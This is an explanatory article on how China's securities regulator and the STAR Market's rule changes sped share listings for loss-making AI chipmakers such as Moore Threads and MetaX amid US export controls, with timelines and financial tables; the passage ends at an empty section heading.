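# Why China's securities regulator speeds capital to AI chipmakers under US export controls

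## What does the securities regulator do, and what did US export controls change for Chinese chipmakers?

The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) regulates China's securities markets and decides which companies may sell shares to the public on the mainland. It was founded in 1992 and reports directly to the State Council, China's cabinet. Wu Qing has chaired it since February 2024. The agency supervises companies that issue shares, and it can investigate and penalise them. It also has authority over the stock exchanges and appoints their chairpersons and chief executives. It sometimes intervenes in trading, as in late 2023 and early 2024, when it told some institutional investors not to sell in order to steady share prices.

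The important part of this system for chip companies is the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's technology board. Xi Jinping announced it in November 2018, during the trade war with the United States, and it opened on 22 July 2019. It accepts companies that have no profits yet. Individuals may trade there only if they have at least 500,000 yuan in their accounts and two years of trading history, which keeps out most small savers. By July 2026, its listed companies had a combined market value of 15.5 trillion yuan, about $2.3 trillion.

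The STAR Market also tested a new way of admitting companies. Until then, the CSRC approved or rejected each offering, and its requirements on size and sustained profit drove many Chinese companies to list in New York or Hong Kong. Under registration-based listing, the exchange reviews the company first. The company files its prospectus, exchange staff question it in writing about its technology, accounts and risks, and the exchange's listing committee votes. The file then goes to the CSRC, which can send questions back and has 20 working days to register or refuse the offering. Caixin's *China's MetaX Wins IPO Nod as AI Chipmakers Race to Go Public* (2025) describes the "green light" that MetaX, a Shanghai designer of graphics processing units (GPUs), got in October 2025. That approval came from the exchange, and MetaX still needed the CSRC's registration before it could sell shares.

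The registration system is less automatic than its name suggests. Listings slowed within months of the 2019 opening, as officials avoided companies that might embarrass Xi. In November 2020 the authorities stopped the payments company Ant Group's share sale just before it was due. How fast an application moves is partly a policy choice, so the speed of AI chipmakers' applications since 2025 is evidence of what officials want.

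### The US controls, 2022 to 2026

Several companies help produce an AI accelerator, the chip that does the calculations for training and running AI models. A designer draws the circuit, a foundry such as Taiwan's TSMC makes it on silicon wafers, and a packaging firm joins the finished piece to its memory. Most of China's AI chip start-ups only design chips, so US rules can affect them by restricting their suppliers, even where no American company sells them anything.

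The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes those rules. It began on 7 October 2022 by requiring a licence to send China any chip above a set performance level. The requirement also covered chips from foreign factories that use US technology, software or tools. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) notes that advanced chips cannot be made without these. The same package restricted chipmaking equipment and some work by US persons. Nvidia's best accelerators exceeded the performance limit, so the company made slower versions for Chinese customers. TSMC could still make weaker chips for Chinese designers, but it needed a licence to make them chips that matched Nvidia's best.

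In October 2023 the bureau changed the threshold after learning that some chips just below it trained AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. It also added the chip developers Biren and Moore Threads and their subsidiaries, 13 Chinese organisations in all, to the Entity List. Suppliers need a US licence to send controlled goods to organisations on this list. Any foundry making chips for the 13 now needed a licence before delivering them, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a note by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Orders from designers not on the list could also face scrutiny. The bureau told foundries that a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory very probably needed a licence, whatever the customer said about its speed. The foundry had to investigate such an order, and if doubts remained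 it had to ask the bureau for guidance or apply for a licence.

The December 2024 controls targeted inputs, adding restrictions on more chipmaking equipment and, for the first time, on high-bandwidth memory. This is stacked memory that sits beside an accelerator and supplies it with data. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominated its production. A Chinese designer could have a finished circuit and a factory willing to make it, but still lack the memory needed for a usable product.

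A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security reversed the burden of proof at the foundry. Its January 2025 rule presumes that any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre process or finer is a controlled data-centre chip. The presumption can be rebutted if the designer is on an approved list, or if the foundry or an approved packaging firm attests that the final package holds fewer than 30 billion transistors. (Nvidia's A100, from 2020, has 54 billion.) The limit rises in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory. Companies headquartered in China cannot join the approved list because the bureau believes they risk "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information" to foundries. The bureau had seen repeated attempts to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

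In April 2025 the Trump administration halted exports of the H20, a processor Nvidia had designed to comply with US limits on sales to China. It let them resume three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026).

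On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formally replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two limits. These are a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second and a "total processing performance" of 21,000, a measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The ordinary control threshold for total processing performance is 4,800, so the higher limit opened a wide range of chips to possible approval. Chips that exceed either limit still face a presumption of denial. Approval also carries strict conditions: shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the volume that goes to US customers, exports may not delay American orders, and an independent US laboratory must test samples before export.

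US policy changed direction again later in 2026. On 31 May the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that exports to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need a licence, as they have since November 2023. A broader rule took effect on 19 November. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule's purpose is to stop Chinese customers from renting abroad the computing power they cannot import.

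Under the rule summarised by the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to roughly 750 H200s. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need licences, except those for qualifying US-headquartered users. The rule also narrows the ways to rebut the foundry presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent is headquartered. This makes it harder for Chinese designers to work with TSMC, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

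### A protected market and a broken supply chain

These rules help a company like MetaX by keeping its strongest competitor out of the Chinese market, but they also cut the company off from the suppliers it would need to take that competitor's place.

US export controls have forced Chinese internet companies that once bought Nvidia chips by default to try domestic ones. This helps new GPU makers, which need such customers to find the faults in their hardware and software. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that Washington may be giving Huawei, Cambricon and others a market opening that subsidies never could. The article is an investor's column, and its $70 billion figure is best read as a guess at the size of that opening.

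China's government is also limiting Nvidia's sales there. In July 2025, just after the United States let H20 sales resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Beijing has since restricted imports of the H200. According to Reuters reporting carried in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s are in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Chinese approval. Washington had cleared ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping without explaining why.

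US controls alone don't explain the chip shortage, which matters for interpreting the listing policy. Beijing could have eased the shortage in 2026 by letting in the Hong Kong chips. AsiaOne reports that it held most of them back to reduce dependence on US technology, even as Chinese demand for computing power was growing. The US and Chinese governments therefore both protect MetaX's market, for different reasons, and either could reopen it.

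MetaX's C500 relied on a supply chain subject to US rules, and US sanctions halted its production. Its successors, the C600 and C700, use a domestic supply chain, with mass production of the C600 planned for the first quarter of 2026. These details come from an AI-generated digest that Caixin attaches to its story, so they deserve some caution, but they are consistent with the rules. MetaX was not among the companies added to the Entity List in October 2023, but a designer could lose access to its foundry without being listed, because the performance limits and the foundry presumption apply to the chip itself.

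A chip designer that switches foundries has to redo much of the physical design, because engineers lay out a chip for one factory's process, using that factory's design rules and pre-tested circuit blocks. The designer also has to make and correct test chips, and find memory and packaging that the new foundry can work with. Chinese foundries face controls on their own equipment, so the designer must compete for scarce capacity as well.

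The controls on investment are newer and get less attention. A US Treasury rule, in force since 2 January 2025, bars US persons from investing in Chinese companies that design chips above the export-control threshold, and requires them to report investments in companies that design chips below it. The rule covers the usual ways a start-up raises money, such as venture rounds and joint ventures. It exempts publicly traded shares, so an American fund that may not back a young GPU company can, in principle, buy a passive stake once the company has listed.

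MetaX works in the field that the Treasury's rule targets. Former executives of the US chipmaker AMD founded it in 2020, and with that background it might once have sought American venture capital. How much it would have raised is unknown, and public and private Chinese investors were already funding the sector. The rule probably hurt MetaX less than the loss of the C500 did, but it removed one alternative to Chinese money when the company had a second supply chain to pay for.

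### Why a chip designer needs years of outside money

Nearly all the spending on an accelerator comes before the first sale. The designer pays engineers for several years, licenses design software and circuit blocks, and buys a set of masks, the stencils the foundry uses to print the chip. If the first chips have a serious fault, the designer has to buy another set. A second team has to write the software that lets customers run their existing AI models on the new hardware, and few buyers will place a large order until that software works. The designer also has to pay for wafers and memory months before the finished cards reach a customer.

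Banks are poorly suited to financing chip development because a design company owns little that a lender could seize and has no steady income to pay interest. Shareholders can wait for a return, and they share the gain if the chip sells. Export controls lengthen that wait. A company that has to redesign its chip for a new factory pays some development costs twice while losing its revenue from the old product.

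MetaX had lost about 3.1 billion yuan since 2022, according to the same digest, when it sought to raise 3.9 billion yuan ($548 million) on the STAR Market to develop high-performance GPUs. Caixin takes the fundraising figure from the prospectus. The first chip from MetaX's domestic supply chain was not yet in mass production. Before 2019, the CSRC required companies to show sustained profit, so MetaX could not have listed on the mainland under those rules.

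## What did the regulator say it wanted?

Chinese officials explained the policy in their own terms and referred to US export controls only indirectly. "Hard tech" is their label for companies built on difficult core technology, such as chips. "New quality productive forces" is the leadership's term for growth driven by advanced technology. China Daily's *Nation eyes capital mkts to fund productivity* (2024) defines it by "revolutionary technology breakthroughs", new ways of combining labour and capital, and industrial upgrading. "Self-reliance" means depending less on foreign technology. A drug developer or a rocket company can claim these labels as easily as a chipmaker, so it matters a lot which industries officials named, and when.

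### The official texts, April 2024 to November 2026

On 19 April 2024 the CSRC issued 16 measures to help technology companies raise money. Zan Xiuli (2024) reported in *Support for Technology Companies to List, Restructure and Issue Bonds*, for the state-run China Securities Journal, that their purpose was to promote new quality productive forces. The CSRC promised companies that achieve breakthroughs in "key core technologies" priority in listings, mergers and bond issues, through a fast-track "green channel". It also promised to support unprofitable companies that own such technology and have a large potential market. Zan does not mention a favoured industry or foreign restrictions.

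The green channel was an exception to the tighter controls on share offerings that the authorities had introduced in 2023. That year, 313 companies listed, 27% fewer than in 2022, according to the Bank of China researcher Li Peijia (2024), in *Finance and Technology "Empowering Each Other"*. Draft rules in spring 2024 then raised the profit tests for the main boards and for ChiNext, Shenzhen's board for growth companies, but left the STAR Market's financial tests unchanged. Li expected fewer listings overall and saw the green channel as a way to keep technology companies funded in the meantime.

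On 23 May 2024, the CSRC official Zhou Xiaozhou told a Beijing forum that financing priority would go to companies that "break foreign strangleholds in core technologies", according to Global Times' *Chinese firms breaking foreign strangleholds in core technologies will enjoy financing priority* (2024). This is the most direct link between the listing policy and foreign pressure attributed to a CSRC official in these years, but the wording may not be Zhou's. Global Times, which belongs to the Communist Party's press, was paraphrasing a report in the Shanghai Securities Journal. Zhou was also presenting the CSRC's 16 measures, which mention breakthroughs in core technologies but not foreigners. The paraphrase is still plausible, because "stranglehold" is the usual Chinese image for technology that a foreign government could cut off.

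The CSRC followed on 19 June 2024 with eight measures for the STAR Market. The CSRC (2024) gave priority to hard-tech companies making breakthroughs in core technologies, and again welcomed unprofitable ones because of their high spending, long development cycles and uncertain prospects. It listed self-reliance, new quality productive forces and Shanghai's development among its aims, but did not mention chips, AI or foreign restrictions anywhere in the full text. Introducing the measures that day, Chairman Wu Qing called for an atmosphere that "encourages innovation and tolerates failure", as translated in Xinhua's *China unveils new measures to deepen reform of STAR market* (2024).

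The CSRC named AI in February 2025, in its *Opinions on Implementing the Five Major Financial "Articles" Well in the Capital Market* (2025). It promised more support for eight strategic industries: AI, aerospace, new energy, new materials, advanced equipment, biomedicine, quantum technology and "next-generation information technology". The last category normally includes chips, though the CSRC did not use the word.

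Seven agencies, including the CSRC, the central bank and the Ministry of Science and Technology, issued a wider package on 14 May 2025. Its stated aim, given in the title, is to support a high level of self-reliance in science and technology. Science & Technology Review's *Seven Departments Build a New Ecosystem for Technology Finance* (2025) summarises it as a chain of state venture money, cheaper loans, easier access to the stock and bond markets, and insurance. The summary includes listing support for core-technology companies but does not single out chips or AI. It also includes "counter-cyclical" control of new share issues, which in practice means letting more companies list in a strong market and fewer in a weak one. The consultancy Trivium China noted in *Beijing launches coordinated push to finance tech self-sufficiency* (2025) that most of the package's key measures were already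 familiar.

A month later the CSRC issued the opinions that created the growth tier, the part of the STAR Market for companies not yet profitable. The CSRC named AI, commercial space and the "low-altitude economy" (drones and other low-flying aircraft) as new fields for the fifth listing standard, the route for companies with little or no revenue. *CSRC Sets Up a Growth Tier on the STAR Market* (Zan, 2025) also lists investor protection among the aims. In *SSE Answers Reporters' Questions on the Release of Supporting Business Rules*, the Shanghai Stock Exchange called the reform a response to "changes in internal and external environments", which could mean US chip controls, tariffs or weak foreign investment.

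The exchange was more direct in its own publicity. *First Anniversary of the "Eight Measures"* (2025) described the share offerings of four unprofitable companies, including a silicon wafer maker and a chip designer, as helping to make the semiconductor industry chain "independent". But the exchange toned down the language in its growth-tier rules between the draft and the final version. Its explanatory note to the draft gave "high-level" technological self-reliance as an aim, which the final note replaced with "technological innovation", adding investor protection. The exchange did not explain the change, and one phrase in an annex is weak evidence.

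Wu spoke about AI again on 17 June 2026, at the annual Lujiazui Forum in Shanghai. He said the CSRC would extend the fifth standard to AI and support good developers of large AI models in going public, but he did not name the companies that make their chips. AI had been on the list a year earlier, but the exchange's detailed rules for it were still new. He also promised support for quantum technology, biomanufacturing and "embodied" AI (mainly robots), and for consumer and service companies on ChiNext. According to the China Securities Journal's *CSRC to Launch Two STAR Market Reforms* (2026), he warned that the regulator would punish people who used technology as a cover for hyping fashionable concepts, manipulating prices or insider trading.

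Wu sounded more cautious five months later, when he spoke at an academic conference on 14 November 2026. According to *Latest Speech by CSRC Chairman Wu Qing (Full Text)* (2026), published by the financial site JRJ, he said that people understood AI's technical paths, commercial prospects and risks better but also disagreed about them more. He asked for more research on how well the listing system suits "large and new-type" technology companies and how to respond to the risks, while managing the pace of their listings. He also wanted good companies from consumer sectors and older industries to list, so that the market would develop in a balanced way.

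Wu presented these as questions for scholars and announced no limit on listings, but he had reason to worry about their pace. He noted that the mainland market has more than 200 million stock investors and 800 million holders of investment funds, so a collapse in newly listed technology shares could hurt many households. He spoke of geopolitical conflict, external uncertainty, and "hard tech" companies that deserve precise support, but he did not mention chips or export controls.

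### Patient capital

Several of these texts also address how companies are funded before they list. Patient capital is the official term for long-term money from investors who accept risk and delayed returns. The Communist Party's Politburo called for more of it on 30 April 2024. Wu conceded in his June 2025 speech that China still had too little, according to Chen (2025), a reporter for the Taiwanese financial site Anue. The economists Zhu and Shen (2026) call the problem a "patience gap": new industries need long, stable funding from people who tolerate losses, but most investors prefer quick returns at low risk.

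Wu wanted social security funds, insurers and industrial companies to put more money into private equity funds, which buy stakes in companies before they list. These institutions have reasons to accept a long wait for returns. A social security fund holds reserves for future pensions, a life insurer collects premiums years before it pays claims, and an industrial company may care more about securing a supplier than about selling its stake at a profit. The state also contributes directly. Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026) reports the launch of a national venture capital guidance fund of about 1 trillion yuan ($144 billion) for early-stage, small, long-term and hard-tech investments. Officials also intend the fund to attract insurance and social security money.

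Even an insurer that can invest for the long term will avoid a chip designer that expects five years of losses if the insurer's investment manager is reviewed every year. The CSRC therefore called in February 2025 for professional investors to adopt assessment periods of three years or more. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the seven-agency package as *Certain Policy Measures to Accelerate the Construction of the Science and Technology Finance System*. CSET infers that officials were trying to overcome investors' reluctance to back newer companies, and it describes some of the methods, such as pension fund investment in smaller technology companies, as potentially riskier.

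Other rules favour investors who hold their shares for longer. Under "reverse linkage", a venture fund that has held its stake for longer before the listing may sell it sooner afterwards. In CCTV News's *A Test Plot within the Test Plot* (2025), the finance professor Tian Lihui gave the example of shares that a fund receives in a corporate restructuring, where the lock-up could fall from 36 months to 12 after five years of investment. The eight measures of June 2024 also included a trial that gives institutions a larger allocation in an unprofitable company's share offering if they lock up more of their shares for longer.

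Officials want investors to be patient, and their work on exits supports that aim. A venture fund has a limited life and has to return money to its own investors, and a stake in an unlisted chip designer doesn't provide cash for wages or pensions. If the company lists, the fund can wait out the lock-up, sell its shares to the public and return the cash, which the insurer or state fund behind it can then invest in the next start-up. An investor who expects that opportunity in year six is more willing to put money into a start-up in year one.

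China depends heavily on this route. About nine in ten STAR Market companies had private equity backing before they listed, according to Zan's 2025 coverage. Li cites research that more than 90% of Chinese private fund projects rely on a listing for their exit, against about 5% in the United States, where mergers and sales to other funds dominate. In the same report, Li puts the share of exits through listings at 31% after the 2023 squeeze, down from around 40%. The 90% figure can't measure the same thing as these, and Li doesn't reconcile them, so it is best treated as a sign of dependence, not a precise rate. The squeeze left funds holding companies they could not easily sell.

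The CSRC has tried to expand the other ways investors can exit funds. It is making permanent the trials in which investors sell their fund stakes to one another, and it is improving a scheme that lets a fund hand listed shares directly to its investors instead of selling them all at once. On the same day as the eight measures, the State Council also issued 17 measures for venture capital, covering both sources of money and exits (Shi, 2024, *Fresh measures to enthuse VC sector*).

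Wu said in November 2026 that social security, insurance and pension money had bought a net 1.5 trillion yuan of mainland shares since 2024. In most stock exchange purchases, the money goes to the previous owner of the shares rather than to the company. These purchases help a chip designer indirectly, by supporting the price at which it can issue new shares and its early investors can sell theirs.

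### How much did export controls have to do with it?

Export controls probably explain who got priority better than they explain why the CSRC reformed its listing rules in the first place.

The main evidence for a direct link is that officials repeatedly gave priority to core technologies. They favoured companies developing substitutes for difficult technologies over fast-growing technology companies in general, and in May 2025 they put self-reliance in the title of a policy on finance. By then US rules had cut Chinese designers off from the best foreign chips and from much of the manufacturing they needed, so AI accelerators fitted that priority unusually well. The exchange's remark about an independent semiconductor chain also supports the link.

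The absence of the words "export controls" is weak evidence against the link. Chinese officials often speak of "self-reliance" when discussing this sort of problem. They may also prefer not to present a company's listing as a response to US restrictions, since that could invite more.

US chip controls alone don't explain the policy's scope or timing. The STAR Market began admitting unprofitable companies before the October 2022 controls, and by June 2025 it had listed 54 of them. The 20 that had used the fifth standard were all biopharmaceutical companies. When the CSRC widened that standard, it added rockets and drones as well as AI, and in 2026 the humanoid robot maker Unitree had one of the year's fastest listing reviews, according to Global Times' *China's top securities regulator to expand support for IPOs in AI field* (2026). The regulator's support also extends to consumer brands on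 ChiNext.

Some of the reform also reversed the regulator's own earlier restrictions. The CSRC spoke of "restarting" the fifth listing standard, which is for unprofitable companies, and the green channel followed a squeeze on listings that had left venture funds unable to sell their investments. Any government that wanted a venture capital industry would have had to let funds sell again at some point.

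Officials also say openly that they want a stronger stock market. In the November speech Wu pointed to rising dividends and the growing share of "new economy" companies in the market. The brokerage analyst Li Qiusuo made a similar argument about AI, telling Zan (2026), in *Deepening Capital Market Reform*, that China is among the leaders in AI but has few listed AI companies, so new listings would give investors more to buy. Another analyst, Yao Pei, expected reviewers to keep their hard-tech standards as strict as before. The economist Tian Yun told Global Times that the policy will help China "seize the initiative" in global AI competition. Wu made a milder point about competition between markets, saying that the world's major capital markets were speeding up their reforms to seize the opportunities of innovation.

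On the day Wu announced the growth tier, the Central Financial Commission, the Party body that oversees financial policy, published a programme to make Shanghai a leading international financial centre within five to ten years. The programme's measures included strengthening the STAR Market's hard-tech role, according to the China Securities Journal's *Strengthening the STAR Market's "Hard Tech" Position and Inclusiveness* (2025).

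There is little evidence that rivalry with Hong Kong, where many mainland technology companies list, was also a motive. On the same day as the 16 measures, the CSRC promised to help leading mainland companies list in Hong Kong. 72 such companies had completed the filing for a share offering there in the first year of a new filing system. In February 2025 the CSRC encouraged technology companies to use both domestic and overseas markets, and invited good ones already listed abroad to return. Wu's June 2026 offer to help Hong Kong-listed companies add a mainland listing could bring trading to Shanghai, though he described the goal as developing the two markets together.

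## How did the rules let loss-making AI chipmakers list, and how fast?

The STAR Market has accepted unprofitable companies since 2019, but almost none could list in the two years or so before the reform of June 2025. According to Quan (2025), *Restarting IPOs for Unprofitable Companies*, the last company to list under the fifth listing standard before the halt was a drug developer, on 20 June 2023. On 27 August, the CSRC said it would temporarily slow new listings. Centec, which designs chips for network switches, listed on 14 September 2023 and was the last loss-making company to do so before the reform.

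Officials promised a change long before they made one. In March 2024, before the measures of April and June, the CSRC's Party committee spoke of "prudently" restoring the fifth standard. Private money was scarce in the meantime. Zhao Lidong, chairman of the Shanghai AI chip designer Enflame, said that raising funds in 2023 and 2024 was "very challenging" for the whole sector, according to Yicai's *Enflame's Stock Almost Triples in Value as Tencent-Backed Chipmaker Debuts in Shanghai* (2026).

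### The "1+6" package

Wu Qing announced the "1+6" reform on 18 June 2025. The "1" refers to the growth tier together with the restart of the fifth standard, and the "6" refers to six supporting measures.

The growth tier has no entry test of its own. A newly listed company enters on its first trading day if it made a loss in the previous financial year, based on net profit with or without one-off items, whichever is lower. Thirty-two existing companies that had not made a profit since listing entered when the exchange published the final rules in July.

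To leave, a new company must meet the STAR Market's first listing standard. Under the Shanghai Stock Exchange's draft, that means either a profit in each of the last two years, totalling at least 50 million yuan, or a profit in the latest year with revenue of at least 100 million yuan. Older companies need only their first annual profit. The exchange says the stricter rule is meant to encourage faster research and sales. The difference is small for a GPU designer with hundreds of millions of yuan in revenue, since one profitable year is enough under either rule.

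The fifth standard sets no minimum revenue or profit. It requires an expected market value of at least 4 billion yuan, a large potential market, the necessary central government approvals, and some proven progress, such as a drug in clinical trials.

Companies on this route may also name "senior professional institutional investors" among their shareholders, as evidence that experienced investors have already put money into them. Under the criteria in the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Answers Reporter's Questions on the Release and Implementation of Supporting Business Rules*, such an investor must, within the past five years, have backed at least five companies that listed on the STAR Market, or more than ten that listed on major exchanges at home and abroad. It must also have held at least 3% of the applicant, or invested more than 500 million yuan in it, for 24 months before the application.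 Reviewers treat such an investor as a reference point, and companies without one can still apply.

In an ordinary application, the exchange puts the prospectus online when it accepts it, and also publishes its questions and the company's answers. Competitors can read them for months before the company knows whether it will raise any money. Pre-review lets the company submit the same documents in confidence. The exchange questions it as it would in a formal review, and the company then decides whether to file. If it files, the exchange promises a faster formal review but does not guarantee approval.

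A chip designer under US sanctions needs to protect details of its supply chain as well as its circuit designs. Reviewers want to know who makes its chips and whether supply is secure, and a public answer could lead US officials to the foundry or an intermediary. Pre-review delays that disclosure, and a company that withdraws at this stage never reveals that it applied. But a company that formally files must publish the earlier questions and answers, except where it wins an exemption for state or commercial secrets.

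The remaining measures let unprofitable applicants sell new shares to existing shareholders during the review, eased later fundraising by listed companies, and promised more STAR Market funds and hedging products.

### The route Moore Threads and MetaX took

MetaX and Moore Threads, a Beijing GPU designer founded in 2020 by a former head of Nvidia's China business, filed within two weeks of the announcement. Yicai's *China Approves Star Market IPOs for More Unprofitable Tech Firms* lists both among the unprofitable applicants that did not use the revived fifth standard, although China Daily's *STAR Market to introduce new growth tier* (2025) described that standard as a route for biomedicine and semiconductor companies.

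Two STAR Market standards admit loss-making companies that already have sales. One requires 200 million yuan of revenue in the latest year, heavy research spending and an expected market value of 1.5 billion yuan. The other requires 300 million yuan of revenue and a market value of 3 billion yuan. Moore Threads had revenue of 438 million yuan in 2024, enough to meet either revenue requirement.

Pre-review can't have helped them either, because the exchange accepted both applications on 30 June 2025, about two weeks before it issued the final pre-review rules. Moore Threads had begun preparing before Wu's speech. Its board approved the share sale on 15 May, and the bank sponsoring the offering cleared it internally on 29 May, according to CITIC Securities' sponsorship letter for Moore Threads (2025). For these two companies, the main change in June was that the authorities became more willing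 to admit applicants whom the 2019 rules already allowed.

### How fast the applications moved

| | Moore Threads | MetaX | Enflame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application accepted | 30 June 2025 | 30 June 2025 | – |
| Exchange committee approval | 26 September 2025 | 24 October 2025 | – |
| CSRC registration | 29 October 2025 | 13 November 2025 | by 10 July 2026 |
| First trading day | 5 December 2025 | 17 December 2025 | 11 September 2026 |
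| Sum raised | 8.0 billion yuan | 4.2 billion yuan | 6.1 billion yuan |
| First-day gain | about 425% | about 690% | 179% |

The exchange's listing committee voted on Moore Threads 88 days after its application was accepted, as Niu's *Sci-Tech Innovation Accelerates Again* reported on the day of the approval, and on MetaX after 116 days. Some reports, including TMTPost's *China's AI Chip Race Accelerates as "Local Nvidias" Advance IPO Plans* (2025), wrongly give these figures as the time to the CSRC's registration, which came about four months after acceptance for Moore Threads and four and a half for MetaX. Moore Threads began trading 158 days after acceptance. MetaX took 170 days, according to TrendForce's *Chinese GPU Makers Pick up Pace in Going Public* (2025).

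Moore Threads went from acceptance to committee approval faster than any other company the STAR Market's committee had approved in 2025, according to Chongqing Business Daily's *Valued at 53.7 Billion Yuan, What Is Holding Moore Threads Up?* (2025). Caixin's *Chinese Chipmaker Moore Threads Gets Fast Track Approval to $1.1 Billion IPO* (2025) notes that it did so despite deep losses and US sanctions. Enflame's path looks longer because it registered in August 2024, during the freeze, for the tutoring that Chinese companies undergo before applying to list.

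Companies outside chipmaking also benefited. Healthgen, a Wuhan company that makes medical proteins from plants, was the first to clear the committee under the restored fifth standard, on 1 July 2025. The next unprofitable companies to clear it were a drug developer and Eswin, which makes silicon wafers. In the first half of 2026 the exchange accepted 49 STAR Market applications, 24 of them from loss-making companies. Chip and circuit companies made up nearly 40% of the 49, and the others included robot makers, rocket companies and drug developers (Yang, 2026, *IPO Filings Surge in the First Half*). All seven applicants that used the fifth standard were in biomedicine or medical engineering.

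ChiNext, the Shenzhen board, opened a comparable route in April 2026 with its fourth listing standard. It requires a market value of 3 billion yuan, revenue of 200 million yuan and average revenue growth of 30% a year over three years. Its target industries include advanced chips, memory, AI, biomedicine and new materials. By the end of June, eight companies had applied, hoping to raise more than 19 billion yuan in total.

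So the rules opened listings broadly, and chipmakers were the largest group. The speed of Moore Threads' application is a stronger sign of special treatment, though a single record-breaking application could also reflect a well-prepared file.

### What Moore Threads did with the money

Moore Threads sold 70 million shares at 114.28 yuan each, for about 8 billion yuan. Underwriters took more than 400 million, which left roughly 7.6 billion. The losses and research spending in CITIC's letter allow a rough estimate of how long that money might last.

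| Million yuan | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net loss | 1,894 | 1,703 | 1,618 | 271 |
| Research and development | 1,116 | 1,334 | 1,359 | 557 |

At the 2024 rate, the proceeds would cover more than four years of losses, or between five and six years of research spending. The company planned to spend the money on three new chips: one for AI training and inference, one for graphics, and one that combines several processors for uses such as robots. Some would also go to working capital.

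Moore Threads could not spend its offering proceeds at once, because chip development takes years. A week after listing, it said it would place up to 7.5 billion yuan of idle proceeds in deposits and similar low-risk products. Chinese companies routinely hold offering proceeds this way, so the announcement was less odd than it looked from a company that had just told investors it needed the money.

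Moore Threads held 5.39 billion yuan in cash at the end of September 2026, 41% less than nine months earlier, according to Zheng's *Moore Threads Returns to Profit in the Third Quarter* (Yicai, 2026). Its operations used 3.31 billion yuan over those nine months. Its inventory of chips and components grew by about 2 billion yuan to 3.36 billion, which exceeded its revenue for the period, and its advance payments to suppliers rose by about 0.8 billion. It spent 1.34 billion yuan on research over the same nine months, more than in all of 2025, according to Shanghai Securities Journal's *Quarterly Core Profit Turns Positive* (2026).

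Outsiders can't trace how the company spent the proceeds of the share sale, because its cash balance mixes them with other money. But increases in inventory and prepayments absorbed about twice as much cash as research did. The company attributes the purchases to larger production and "strategic" stockpiling, which makes sense for a designer on the Entity List that may not be able to reorder a part next year. CITIC's letter had warned that suppliers wanted payment in advance. Cambricon, an older AI chip designer listed in Shanghai since 2020, shows the same pattern, with 11.7 billion yuan of inventory. Research is also becoming more expensive. At the third-quarter rate of 571 million yuan, 7.6 billion yuan would fund just over three years of research.

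Moore Threads' sales have grown much faster than it forecast. In its prospectus, the company expected to make a profit in 2027 at the earliest, but it earned 38 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026 on revenue of 3.29 billion. Without one-off items, it lost 131 million yuan. Its costs still slightly exceeded its revenue, and Bu (2026), in *Moore Threads' Third-Quarter Revenue Up 1,773.9%*, points out that investment gains and other income made up the difference. If the growth tier's exit test, like its entry test, uses the lower of profit with and without one-off items, Moore Threads would need a strong last quarter to leave the tier next spring.

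It is already preparing to raise more money through a share sale in Hong Kong. In August 2026 it published draft articles of association for the sale, with the date and number of shares left blank.

### Memory makers and the Hong Kong route

The three GPU designers together raised about 18.3 billion yuan in Shanghai. CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, the working memory in computers and servers, planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan on its own. The CSRC registered CXMT's offering on 12 June 2026, and Xinhua's *China greenlights IPO registration of major memory chipmaker CXMT* (2026) ranked the planned offering as the second-largest in the STAR Market's history. Yangtze Memory, which makes flash chips for storage, has since filed for a $4.6 billion listing there.

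CXMT matters for AI because it makes DRAM, which is stacked to form high-bandwidth memory. But it is a poor example of the state rescuing a loss-maker, because it owns factories and entered a memory boom. By October it expected more than 130 billion yuan of profit for the first nine months of 2026, over four times what it had planned to raise, and its chairman was proposing a large share buyback.

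Biren, a Shanghai GPU designer, began pre-listing tutoring on the mainland in September 2024 but listed in Hong Kong instead. A mainland company that lists there files with the CSRC, while Hong Kong's exchange and securities regulator review the offering. The CSRC's notice allowed Biren to issue up to 372 million shares and let 57 existing shareholders convert 873 million unlisted shares into shares they could sell in Hong Kong. Biren's prospectus of 22 December 2025 offered 248 million shares at up to HK$19.60 each, for a maximum of about HK$4.9 billion, and trading began on 2 January 2026.

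Kunlunxin, the chip unit of the search company Baidu, filed confidentially in Hong Kong the same week. Hong Kong already let technology companies keep their applications private, and the Shanghai exchange says it drew on foreign markets' experience in designing pre-review. The two cities therefore offer mainland chip designers fairly similar terms in 2026. Hong Kong also brings in foreign currency and international investors, while the first-day gains in Shanghai suggest that mainland investors will pay more.

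### Large-model developers join in

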